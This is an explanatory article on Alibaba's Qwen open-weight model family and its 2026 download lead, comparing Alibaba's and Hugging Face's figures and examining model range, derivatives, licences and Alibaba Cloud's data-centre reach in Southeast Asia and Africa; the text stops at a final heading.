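# Alibaba's Qwen Download Lead in 2026: Range of Models and Cloud Distribution

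## What Alibaba and Hugging Face reported in August 2026

Qwen is a family of AI models that the Chinese company Alibaba trains and releases for anyone to download and run. In mid-August 2026, two publications put it far ahead of its rivals in downloads. On 14 August, Hugging Face, the US company that runs the largest public site for sharing AI models, released *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, a survey of activity on that site. The next day, Bloomberg reported an emailed statement from Alibaba in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). The article put Qwen's total at more than 3 billion downloads, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, and called Qwen the world's No. 1 AI model.

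That title is too broad, because the figures support only the claim that developers download Qwen's files more often than those of any other freely available model family. Download counts leave out the best-known OpenAI and Anthropic models, which run on servers those companies control and can't be downloaded.

### Who supplied which figure

The 3 billion figure is Alibaba's own, as are two others in the email: more than 460 Qwen models released and more than 300,000 derivatives, which are models people have made from Qwen by further training, compression or conversion. The totals for Google and Meta come from Hugging Face and cover only downloads from its own site, the Hugging Face Hub, in 2026. Hugging Face's comparable figure for Qwen, which Bloomberg left out of its story, was about 2.045 billion in the first seven months of the year, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion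 Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026).

This changes the size of the lead. On the Hub's figures Qwen had about 4.9 times Google's downloads and nine times Meta's. A reader who divides Alibaba's 3 billion by the Hugging Face totals, as Bloomberg's wording invites, gets 7 and 13. The 3 billion takes in other sites as well, and Bloomberg printed no all-site totals for Google or Meta to set against it. (Bloomberg also dated the 3 billion to the past six months, where eWeek calls it cumulative.)

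| Figure or claim | Whose it is | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 3 billion Qwen downloads | Alibaba | All platforms |
| More than 460 Qwen models, more than 300,000 derivatives | Alibaba | No breakdown in Bloomberg's story |
| About 2.045 billion Qwen downloads | Hugging Face | The Hub, January to July 2026 |
| 418 million downloads for Google, 227 million for Meta | Hugging Face | The Hub, January to July 2026 |
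| 151,448 Qwen derivatives | Hugging Face | The Hub |
| Cloud sales in Southeast Asia and Africa give Qwen a reach many rivals lack | Bloomberg | No figures |

Some later coverage mixed up the two sources. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google* (Zhang, 2026), a story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face, which makes Alibaba's claim about its own product look like an outside measurement.

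Bloomberg linked Hugging Face's description of Qwen as one of the largest foundations of open AI to Alibaba's download data. But in the passage as reproduced by Constellation Research, a technology analyst firm, Hugging Face based that description on derivatives. It counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total and 1.8 times the 82,506 derived from Google's models. Qwen's lead over Google is smaller in derivatives than in downloads, where the ratio is 4.9. Hugging Face measured 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day through July. In *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, reported on 1 December that Hugging Face's autumn report put the total above 170,000. That is roughly what the summer's pace would have produced.

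Bloomberg also offered reasons for the lead, without attributing them to Alibaba or Hugging Face. Rai wrote that a broad family of models can reinforce its own growth, because more developers adopt it and build derivatives, which bring in new users. Alibaba then strengthened this cycle, according to Rai, by selling Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in markets including Southeast Asia and Africa. Hugging Face partly supported the first point. It attributed Qwen's popularity as a base for derivatives to steady releases, coverage of many model sizes and a liberal licence, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). The cloud explanation had no such support in August. Bloomberg gave no customer, revenue or usage figures for it, and The Star's *Alibaba AI downloads pass three billion*, a shortened version of the story published in Malaysia, omitted the passage.

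### Alibaba, Qwen and the two sharing sites

Alibaba Group, based in Hangzhou, became known for online shopping. Its cloud arm, Alibaba Cloud, rents computing power and software to other businesses. In September 2026 it operated 107 availability zones (data-centre sites that can fail independently) in 31 regions, by the company's own count in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Cloud Expands Global Infrastructure and AI Portfolio* (2026). Another unit, T-Head, designs AI chips. The Qwen team trains the models, and Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* announced the same month that the next generation, Qwen 4, was in training. Alibaba therefore designs chips, trains models and runs data centres, which helps explain why it gives Qwen away.

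Alibaba released the first open Qwen models in 2023, when developers who wanted a free model usually started from Meta's Llama. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025. Qwen passed Llama in cumulative Hub downloads by October of that year. According to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen leads global open-source AI community with 700 million downloads* (2026), Qwen's downloads in December exceeded those of the next eight developers combined, and by January 2026 the Qwen team put its total on the Hub at 700 million. Those eight include Meta but not Google, although Hugging Face's August figures place Google well ahead of Meta. The omission is a reason for caution about rankings that the press gets from the top-ranked company.

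Most of this counting takes place on the Hub. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study by researchers at MIT, Hugging Face and several other institutions, describes it as the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. The Hub stores models in repositories, and a single model may have several, one for each version or file format. It had 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by August. Hugging Face's figures exclude ModelScope, Alibaba's own model-sharing site, whose users are mainly in China.

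### From publication to use

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful text. The number of parameters largely determines how much memory the model needs. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, while developers of closed models keep them private and sell access to the model.

Alibaba calls its models "open-sourced", as does much of the press, but the company releases less than the standard definition of open source requires. That definition, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, includes information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition and found that none came with the required data recipe. Fuller releases are possible, and Mozilla's chief technology officer points to a public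 consortium in Switzerland that published the weights, data and training code of its national model. Qwen users usually get a permissive licence, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lets them use the model commercially, change it and pass it on. Of the 178 Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 81% came under one of those two licences.

Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in August 2026 under the Apache 2.0 license. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, its weights take up about 54 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary graphics card.

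Suppose a volunteer downloads the files and quantizes them, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits, the weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes plus some overhead, and the model runs on a good gaming computer with some loss of accuracy. The volunteer saves the result as GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, and uploads it to a new repository. The Hub records a download and a derivative. The AI Wire reports that the Qwen team published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models on the Hub, and outsiders published the rest.

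A software firm in Nairobi, for example, might want an assistant that answers customers in Swahili. It could download the original model to three machines, which can add three to the download count, and fine-tune it, or train it further, on a few thousand of its own customer conversations at a tiny fraction of the cost of training from scratch. The number of derivatives goes up by one only if the firm publishes the result. The download count doesn't depend on how many questions the assistant answers, because downloads measure the retrieval of model files, as Friedman writes in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. Alibaba earns nothing from the firm in any of these cases.

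Larger organizations do the same. Ho (2026) reported in *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* that SEA-LION, a Singaporean project that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, had switched from Llama to Qwen as its starting point. Such a decision adds few downloads itself but can determine which model developers across a region build on.

Many businesses would rather not run a model themselves, and the largest models are too big for most of them to run anyway. The largest open model from a Chinese laboratory in the first seven months of 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters, which would take up more than 5 terabytes at 16 bits each. A mixture-of-experts design reduces computation by using only some of the parameters for each piece of text, but all of them generally still have to be in memory. A customer can instead send text to a hosted model and pay by the token, a piece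 of text that is often part of a word. Alibaba Cloud sells Qwen this way through a service called Model Studio, so Alibaba earns money without the customer downloading anything. OpenRouter, an independent service that passes developers' requests to many hosted models, publishes the number of tokens each model handles. It is one of the few public sources of data on the use of hosted models.

### Why Alibaba gives the models away

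Training a large model is expensive, so a company that gives one away has to earn money elsewhere. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026) lists hosted models, cloud computing, chips, support and fine-tuning tools as possible sources of revenue, and Alibaba sells several of these. A developer who has built a product on a small free Qwen model has some reason to rent a larger one from Alibaba Cloud as the product grows, since much of the surrounding software will carry over. eWeek expects the larger developer base to increase demand for Alibaba's AI and cloud services in this way. The chip makers AMD and Nvidia have a similar motive, and each published more than 200 open models in 2026, many of them tuned to show off their own hardware. However, the Apache 2.0 licence lets any competing cloud company host the same Qwen files and keep the revenue, so Alibaba pays for the training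 with no guarantee of gaining the customers.

Whether the plan is working depends partly on how one explains the lead. Some attribute it to the range of models, arguing that Alibaba publishes Qwen in so many sizes and types that developers can find a version for nearly any job, and that each derivative they build makes it easier to choose Qwen again. Others stress distribution, because Alibaba Cloud can offer Qwen to business customers in Southeast Asia, Africa and other markets where many rivals have no comparable channel. An objection to both explanations is that download counts overstate the lead, since the same machine can download the same files many times. Hugging Face cautions that activity on the Hub does not measure hosted use, private deployments or market share.

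## The case that a wide range of models won the lead

The Qwen team publishes models for phones, laptops and data centres, and for tasks from writing code to reading scanned documents. Lambert and Brand attribute much of Qwen's lead to this range. They write that Qwen leads by "releasing numerous models across a range of sizes and abilities", whereas DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is known for a few very large ones. They explain the previous leader's success similarly, writing that Meta's Llama 3 caught on in 2024 because it had a permissive licence and came in several sizes.

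The argument is that developers usually need a model that fits their hardware, task and language, and even the best model is useless to them if it doesn't. A company with one excellent model serves only the developers whose needs match it, whereas Alibaba's range lets it serve many of the others. A developer who has learned to work with Qwen will probably also use it for the next project. theCUBE Research goes furthest, arguing that a company that releases only its most powerful model can win attention, but a full range can become a standard because customers can move from a small model on their own machine to a large hosted one in the same family.

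The download rankings that Lambert and Brand compiled in May 2026 are good evidence for this view because they show that Qwen has popular models at every size. The rankings sort models into seven size classes, from under 1 billion parameters to over 250 billion, and list the ten most downloaded in each. Qwen models appear in all seven lists and fill 27 of the 70 places. Llama, the next most widespread family, appears in five lists. The rankings don't show why developers picked these models.

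### What the 460 models are

Alibaba said it had released more than 300 models as of September 2025, nearly 400 as of January 2026 and more than 460 as of August 2026. The catalogue grew by about half in eleven months, or roughly one model every two days. Most of that growth came before January.

It is unclear whether the total includes Wan, Alibaba's family of image and video generators. Rai and CCPIT, a Chinese state body that promotes trade, both describe the 460 as Qwen models, and Rai doesn't mention Wan. The Next Web, a technology news site, attributes them to Alibaba as a whole in *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*.

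Alibaba's total number of models also makes most sense as a count of repositories, and a single generation can have many of them. The Qwen team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight sizes of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, but Lambert and Brand count 66 models in the complete family.

Six of the eight sizes are dense models, which have 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and use all of them for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which have 30 billion and 235 billion parameters and use only some of them for each token. Their names include both the total and the number used per token, so Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion at a time.

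Training produces more than one version of each size. The team first trained the models on about 36 trillion tokens of text, producing base models that continue whatever text they receive. It then trained them further to follow instructions and work through problems. Developers who plan to do a lot of their own fine-tuning often want the base version, while most others want the finished one. Eight sizes in two versions make at most 16 entries.

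The next increase in entries came from reasoning models. In April 2025 the team presented Qwen3 as an advance because one model could either answer at once or "think" first, writing out intermediate steps, so users no longer had to switch between two models. Alibaba reversed this in July and began publishing separate Instruct and Thinking versions, which doubled the entries for those sizes. It also published quantized copies, each in its own repository, and added vision models and an 80-billion-parameter model with a new design.

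| What Alibaba varied | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A model that fits the available memory | Qwen3-8B |
| Base version | A starting point for fine-tuning | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| Instruct version | Direct answers | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Thinking version | Written-out reasoning before the answer | Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking |
| Quantized copy | The same model at 8 bits per weight, in half the memory | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507-FP8 |
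| Type of input | Images as well as text | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct |
| Design | Faster processing for a given size | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct |

If the rest of the catalogue resembles Qwen3, the 460 entries come from several dozen separately trained models, so the count makes the range look several times wider than it is. Several dozen is still a lot, and a ready-made 8-bit copy saves the user some work.

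Alibaba can afford to offer so many sizes partly because it uses its large models to help train the small ones, which makes each small model comparatively cheap once the flagship exists. In Qwen3, this technique, called distillation, has two stages. The small model first learns to imitate a larger model's answers. It then writes its own answers, and training pushes its choice of each next token towards the choice the larger model would have made. The Qwen team found that this gave small models better results than reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and took less computing.

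All the Qwen3 models in the technical report also use the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and the dense and mixture-of-experts models share the same basic architecture. A developer can usually replace the 4B model with the 14B one by changing a name in the code. This supports theCUBE's claim that customers can grow without leaving the Qwen family.

### Models for images, code and speech

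Many of the models do more than hold conversations. Those with "VL" (for vision-language) in their names take images as well as text, and businesses can use them to read invoices, forms and screenshots. The Coder models specialize in programming, and the smallest in the Qwen2.5 generation has only half a billion parameters. Qwen3-Embedding turns a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, which lets a search engine find relevant documents that don't contain the words in the query. Qwen2-Audio interprets speech and other sounds. Qwen3-Omni takes text, images, audio and video, and can reply in speech. Lambert and Brand leave embedding models and image generators out of their data, so the full range is wider than their count of 66.

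A developer who wants to build a customer-service system may need several of these models at once: an embedding model to find the right page of a manual, a language model to write the answer and perhaps a speech model to take the call. Alibaba can supply all of them, which DeepSeek, for example, can't. Qwen3 also covers 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 in Qwen2.5, so more people can start with a model that is usable in their own language.

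The specialized models also help Alibaba train the next generation. For Qwen3, the team used Qwen2.5-VL to extract text from many PDF documents and the general Qwen2.5 model to clean up the results. It also used the general, mathematical and coding models to write textbooks, exercises and programs as extra training material. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report*, these methods added trillions of tokens to the training data. So a wide range of models can benefit Alibaba somewhat even if outsiders ignore some of them.

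### The releases of 2026

Qwen3.5, which came out in February 2026, is a useful test of whether Alibaba can win users at several sizes at once. Lambert and Brand compared its launch with earlier ones using what they call the Relative Adoption Metric. Raw downloads favour small models, which more people can run, and old ones, which have had longer to accumulate them. The metric therefore compares each model only with others of similar size at the same age:

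RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

Here D is the number of downloads model m has had t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number the tenth-ranked model in m's size class, b, had at the same age. A score above 1 means the model is ahead of the tenth-ranked one. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had about 751,000 downloads after 14 days. The tenth-ranked model in its class had 84,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scored about 8.9.

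| Model | Size class | Score after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1–5B | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 10–50B | 12.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 100–250B | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Over 250B | 10.7 |

All four launches did well, though some individual models from other companies did better. At the same age, DeepSeek's text-recognition model scored 15.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored 19.4. Qwen stands out in these results because it succeeded in four size classes within one generation.

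Alibaba followed Qwen3.5 with Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, and extended the range to larger models. The largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, 4,000 times as many as the smallest Qwen3. Hugging Face lists its 8-bit copy as a separate repository. In August Alibaba added Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*.

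The most popular model in the group, the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, collected more than 13,000 likes on the Hub in its first month, the fastest rise the site had recorded, according to 凤凰网. Alibaba began the Qwen4 series in November with a closed flagship, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. But it released the first smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, with open weights on 4 December.

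### Why size matters

Memory is the main reason that developers need a choice of sizes. To run at a reasonable speed, a model's weights have to fit in the memory of the processor that runs it, and the space they take up is simple to calculate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

| Model | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | Typical home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 0.3 GB | A phone |
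| Qwen3-8B | 16 GB | 4 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory, at 4 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 GB | 16 GB | A server with an 80 GB processor, at 16 bits |

A phone might have 8 GB of memory, shared by the operating system and several apps, so a 0.3 GB model fits easily and a 4 GB model is hard to fit. The 8B model would fill all the memory of the laptop in the table at 16 bits, but at 4 bits it leaves room for other programs. Quantization also lets the 32B model run on a desktop computer with a 24 GB graphics card instead of a server.

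These are minimum figures. Quantized files also contain some numbers for converting the compressed weights back, and a running model stores intermediate results for each token it processes. At 16 bits, Qwen3-8B needs about 147 kilobytes per token for these results, so a document of 32,768 tokens, or around 25,000 English words, adds nearly 5 GB. The total still fits in the laptop's memory.

Developers can compress models much further, though this much compression usually reduces accuracy. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of releases on the Hub that summer, includes a 27-billion-parameter model stored at an average of 1.125 bits per weight. It takes up 3.9 GB, about a fourteenth of its size at 16 bits and close to what the formula predicts.

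A gap in a range of models can leave some users without a good fit for their hardware. Meta's Llama 3 models jump from 11 billion parameters to 70 billion. At 4 bits, the 70B model takes up 35 GB, too much for a 24 GB graphics card, while the 11B model takes up 5.5 GB and leaves most of the card empty. Qwen3-32B takes up 16 GB at 4 bits, which leaves room for a long document. This argument is weaker against Google, whose Gemma 3 family includes a 27B model that fits the same card.

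Users can also choose a model for speed. Qwen3-30B-A3B needs nearly as much memory as the dense 32B model but uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so it can produce text much faster on the same hardware. The newer Qwen4-35B-A3B uses the same approach. Its weights should take up about 17.5 GB at 4 bits, and the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) that a quantized version runs on a 24 GB card.

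Each generation has also made the small models more capable. In the Qwen team's own tests, the Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, respectively. A user could therefore get roughly the same quality with about half the memory, or a better model on the same hardware. Frequent releases thus gave existing users a reason to download Qwen again.

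### From a release to new users

The release of Qwen4-35B-A3B clearly shows the first step of Rai's self-reinforcing cycle. Alibaba put the weights on ModelScope and the Hub at the same time, according to 钛媒体's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B*. Weights are a list of numbers, and running them requires software that supports the model's particular design. oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), an article on a Japanese site, reports same-day support in llama.cpp, which runs models on personal computers, and in vLLM, which serves them to many users at once from a data centre.

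Users of llama.cpp could download and start the model with a single command. The command fetches a converted copy, in GGUF format, that ggml-org, the outside group behind llama.cpp, had already published on the first day. Amazon and Google cloud customers could also select the model, as could companies that buy servers from Dell.

Toolmakers have good reason to move this fast for Qwen, because many of their users will want the new model and the work for one size largely carries over to the others. They also had a head start here, because Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had introduced the Qwen4 architecture more than three months earlier. A small developer with an unusual design may have to write the support itself or wait for volunteers.

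Once the tools work, other people can quantize the model or fine-tune it for medicine, law or a language that the original handles badly. Outsiders do nearly all of this work, including all but 54 of the GGUF conversions on the Hub. The Unsloth account publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning. According to Constellation Research, it is now the third-largest source of models for derivatives on the Hub, after Qwen and Google, and many of its releases are versions of Qwen.

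The cycle starts again when a newcomer finds one of these versions. Someone searching the Hub for a small legal model in Thai, for example, may find several and notice that most were built on Qwen. Qwen probably also has more tutorials and solved problems than less popular families, which is another reason to choose it for a new project. Competitors have built on Qwen too. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the output of its own R1 model, and the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, ranks fourth in its size class in Lambert and Brand's lists.

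### What the derivative counts show

Qwen had 151,448 derivatives in Hugging Face's summer count, 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times that of Llama alone. These ratios imply that Meta had about 58,000 derivatives, with about 32,000 from Llama and the rest from its other models, such as those for images and speech. Qwen's lead among families of language models is therefore larger than the comparison with Meta suggests.

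Hugging Face took the steady flow of new derivatives, 180 to 210 a day, as a sign that adoption doesn't depend only on individual launches. At that rate, developers added about 41,000 in seven months, more than a quarter of the total.

The steady flow of new derivatives is good evidence that developers use Qwen habitually, and Hugging Face describes it as "part of the default workflow" for developers. The steady flow is weaker evidence of a self-reinforcing cycle. If each derivative attracted users who made more derivatives, the daily number should have risen, but it stayed within a narrow range for seven months. The autumn total of more than 170,000 does not clearly show acceleration either. By 2026 the cycle may have been maintaining a high level of activity more than increasing it.

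Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives (fine-tunes and similar adaptations) rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. They exclude GGUF and similar conversions, and anything with five downloads or fewer, so bulk reformatting doesn't explain the rise. They date the turning point to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. From May 2025 Qwen consistently had at least 40% of new derivatives, and that September it passed Llama in total downloads.

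That order fits the idea that derivatives bring in users, but it doesn't prove it. Total downloads include years of past activity, so the lead in that measure would have changed late in any case. The February figure also comes from the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, when interest in Qwen was unusually high. Still, at the start of 2026, *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, published by Lambert's Interconnects, called dethroning Qwen that year "impossible overall".

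Derivative counts also have weaknesses. The Hub links a derivative to its parent model only if the derivative's page names the parent, so the counts miss unlabelled derivatives. They can also include failed experiments that nobody will ever use. AI agents created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds on the Hub in September 2026, 凤凰网 reported, but Hugging Face's figure doesn't separate Qwen derivatives from the rest.

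Alibaba's own figure of more than 300,000 derivatives is about twice Hugging Face's. The Next Web compared the two figures and pointed to ModelScope, which Hugging Face's count leaves out. This may well explain the difference. If so, ModelScope and other sites hold about as many Qwen derivatives as the Hub does, unless Alibaba also defines a derivative more broadly. Developers can upload the same derivative to both ModelScope and the Hub, so a combined total could count it twice. Alibaba's email, as Rai reported it, did not include a counting method. The Hub's figure is safer for comparisons with Meta and Google.

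### What the licences allow

Developers need both software and a licence that allows them to build derivatives of a model, because copyright law generally gives only the owner of a work the right to change and redistribute it.

Apache 2.0 attaches few conditions to this permission. Those who redistribute a model have to include the licence and existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They don't have to publish their changes or pay Alibaba. The licence also grants rights to any patents that contributors hold on their contributions, which matters to companies that are cautious about legal risk.

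Alibaba released every model in the original Qwen3 series, as well as Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0. But not all 460 models are permissively licensed, although The Next Web describes them that way. Alibaba used Apache 2.0 for most Qwen2.5 sizes but set stricter terms for two. The 3B model's research licence forbids commercial use without separate permission. The 72B model's Qwen licence allows commercial use but requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask Alibaba first.

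| Licence | Qwen models | Commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | The original Qwen3 series, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen4-35B-A3B, most Qwen2.5 sizes | Allowed for everyone |
| Qwen licence | Qwen2.5-72B | Allowed, but companies with over 100 million monthly users need permission |
| Qwen research licence | Qwen2.5-3B | Only with separate permission from Alibaba |

Meta's terms for Llama resemble the Qwen licence, with a higher threshold of 700 million monthly users. Meta also requires anyone who publishes a model built on Llama 3 to put "Llama" at the start of its name. Few developers will ever reach the user threshold, but a company still needs someone to read and approve unfamiliar terms, whereas many legal departments already know Apache 2.0 from other software. Meta has since used Apache 2.0 itself, for Muse-Glimmer-30B, a model it released in autumn 2026.

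The licence can also affect legal duties in the EU. The AI Act exempts providers from some documentation requirements if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open licence and the model doesn't pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Constantin considered the licence of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next more important under the Act than the model's new design.

Judging by downloads, the licence seems to matter less to individual users than to companies. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which businesses need permission to use, ranks third in its size class in Lambert and Brand's lists, with 89.4 million downloads. Qwen3-4B, a newer and slightly larger model under Apache 2.0, has 46.3 million. The older model had a head start of about seven months, and many of its users may be researchers or students whom the restriction doesn't affect.

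## The case that Alibaba Cloud gives Qwen reach its rivals lack

A company licensed to use a model still needs computers to run it on and, usually, technical support. Alibaba sells both. Rai named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax as the Chinese rivals losing ground to Qwen. All three publish strong models and sell online access to them, but none has a comparable worldwide cloud business. Customers who want to rent servers, store records and run a model with a single provider can't get most of that from these three companies.

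A bank in Jakarta that already keeps its customer records with Alibaba Cloud, for example, would only have to turn on one more service to try Qwen. Its lawyers have approved the supplier, its engineers know the tools and its accountants pay the bill every month. Trying a model on DeepSeek's own servers would mean approving a new supplier, finding out which country will hold the data and connecting two separate systems. The bank could reasonably choose Qwen even if DeepSeek's model were slightly better.

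Local staff matter too, particularly to companies with few AI specialists. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud sees itself as global backbone for China’s tech expansion* reports that in May 2025 Alibaba Cloud had 18 local service teams, four regional hubs and two global service centres, and offered round-the-clock support in several languages. Alibaba Cloud also reported more than 150 certificates of compliance with privacy, security and industry rules, which a bank or hospital may want to see before signing a contract. A company that only makes models would probably need years to match this support and certification.

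The argument is much weaker against Google, which has both open models and a large cloud business. Models can also reach customers through another company's cloud. Alibaba's Model Studio, for example, hosts models from other developers, and Unity China, which makes game-development software, uses some of them alongside Qwen, according to the Alibaba press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz. Meta also made Llama the most popular open family without a cloud business.

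### How a company in Jakarta or Nairobi gets Qwen

A business can get Qwen in four main ways. They differ in how much work the customer has to do, and only some earn Alibaba money or add to the download count.

| Route | Who gets paid | Where the data go | Does a public download count go up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the model and run it | Sellers of hardware and power, but not Alibaba | Nowhere outside the company | Yes |
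| Rent computers from Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, for computing time | The Alibaba data centre the company chooses | Yes, if the server fetches the weights from a public site |
| Call Model Studio | Alibaba, per token | Alibaba's servers, possibly abroad | No |
| Buy from a local partner | The partner, which may pay Alibaba | The partner and possibly Alibaba | Only if the partner downloads the weights |

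Running a downloaded model takes little software work but a lot of hardware. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's page for a Southeast Asian model built on Qwen, gives one command to install the serving program vLLM and another to download and start the model. The model needs about 55 GB of graphics memory. It produces about 70 tokens per second for a single user on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre processor, and about 49 on the older H100. These processors cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a small firm in Nairobi would more likely use a quantized copy or a smaller model. The Hub would count a download from this page toward AI Singapore's repository, not Alibaba's.

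The Jakarta company could avoid buying a processor by renting a server in Alibaba's Indonesian region, installing the model there and paying for the time the server is on. It would keep control of the model and could fine-tune it, but its engineers would still have to maintain the system. Alibaba also sells software that makes maintenance easier. In July 2025, Alibaba Cloud (2025) introduced a service that loads weights onto new servers faster, and reported that servers running Qwen3-8B started about 90% faster. If the service keeps a copy of the weights in Alibaba's storage, a customer could add dozens of servers without adding to the Hub's download count.

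Model Studio removes nearly all of the technical work. Lion Parcel, an Indonesian delivery company, uses it to read financial documents that staff used to type in by hand. The company sends each document to Qwen-VL-Plus and pays per token. Model Studio also sells access to models that customers can't download. The Business Times' *China's top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models* (2026) reported that Alibaba withheld the weights of its November flagship.

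The drawback of running Qwen on Alibaba Cloud is that the customer's text leaves its premises and may leave the country. A data centre in Jakarta keeps an Indonesian customer's text in the country only if the service the customer wants runs there. Williams (2026) raised the same problem in *Alibaba adds no-code natural-language analytics assistant to its cloud database*, writing that the assistant's practical use in Africa will depend on where it runs and how Alibaba handles data residency (rules about which country data must stay in). A Kenyan hospital would need to know the same two things about Model Studio before sending it patient notes.

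Local partners can build Qwen into their own products and sell them. VisionTech, a Singaporean company, uses Qwen among other models in customer-service bots that it sells to businesses in the region. Those businesses may never learn which model answers the questions. In September 2026 Alibaba made this kind of resale easier with Smart Studio, which lets a company package, price and bill access to AI models under its own brand. A phone company in Nairobi could in principle use it to sell Qwen without mentioning Alibaba.

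Using Qwen through Model Studio doesn't add to its download count, which is a problem for Rai's claim that cloud sales strengthened the cycle behind those downloads. If Lion Parcel processes ten times as many documents next year, Alibaba will earn more, but the download count won't change. Cloud customers can still raise the count indirectly. A developer who tests Qwen on Model Studio may later download a small version for a phone app, and a customer who publishes a derivative gives other people a reason to start from Qwen.

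### Data centres in Southeast Asia

Alibaba Cloud has had its international headquarters in Singapore since 2015, and its network outside China is densest in Southeast Asia. By 2022 it had data centres in five of the region's countries.

| Country | First data centre | Some later additions |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2015 | AI centre opened in July 2025 |
| Malaysia | 2017 | Third data centre in July 2025, two more in Johor in June 2026 |
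| Indonesia | 2018 | Second data centre in 2019 |
| Philippines | 2021 | Second data centre planned for October 2025 |
| Thailand | 2022 | Second data centre in February 2025 |

The Johor data centres form a new public cloud region, Tanner reported in *Alibaba Cloud launches new public cloud region in Johor*. A region is a group of data centres that a cloud company offers to customers as one location. Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, where land and power are scarce, and Alibaba hopes to serve the demand that Singapore can't meet. The new region confirmed Malaysia as the site of Alibaba's largest infrastructure in Southeast Asia, according to Computer Weekly's *Alibaba Cloud opens Johor cloud region* (2026).

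The other big cloud companies have been building in the same places. The next table shows where each had public regions at the end of 2025, excluding regions it had only announced.

| Company | Southeast Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Philippines, Thailand | Sold through a partner in South Africa |
| Amazon | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand | South Africa |
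| Microsoft | Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia | South Africa (two regions) |
| Google | Singapore, Indonesia | South Africa |
| Huawei | At least Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand | South Africa, Egypt |

In Southeast Asia, Alibaba covered one more country than Amazon and three more than Google. This is an advantage for a Philippine bank that has to keep its data in the country. It makes little difference to a company in Jakarta, because all five cloud providers have a region in Indonesia. So Bloomberg's description of a reach that "many rivals lack" is fair if the rivals are DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it doesn't describe Alibaba's position among cloud companies.

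Data centres abroad do not always serve local customers. Alibaba Cloud told KrASIA that it had helped more than 250,000 Chinese businesses expand overseas since 2014. The analyst Chen Jing told the Global Times that Chinese cloud companies used to serve mainly such firms and have only recently begun to compete for local ones (Ma, 2026, *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand*). Some of Alibaba's capacity in Malaysia or Thailand therefore probably runs Chinese games and online shops, which would likely have chosen Alibaba anyway.

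### Which customers use Qwen

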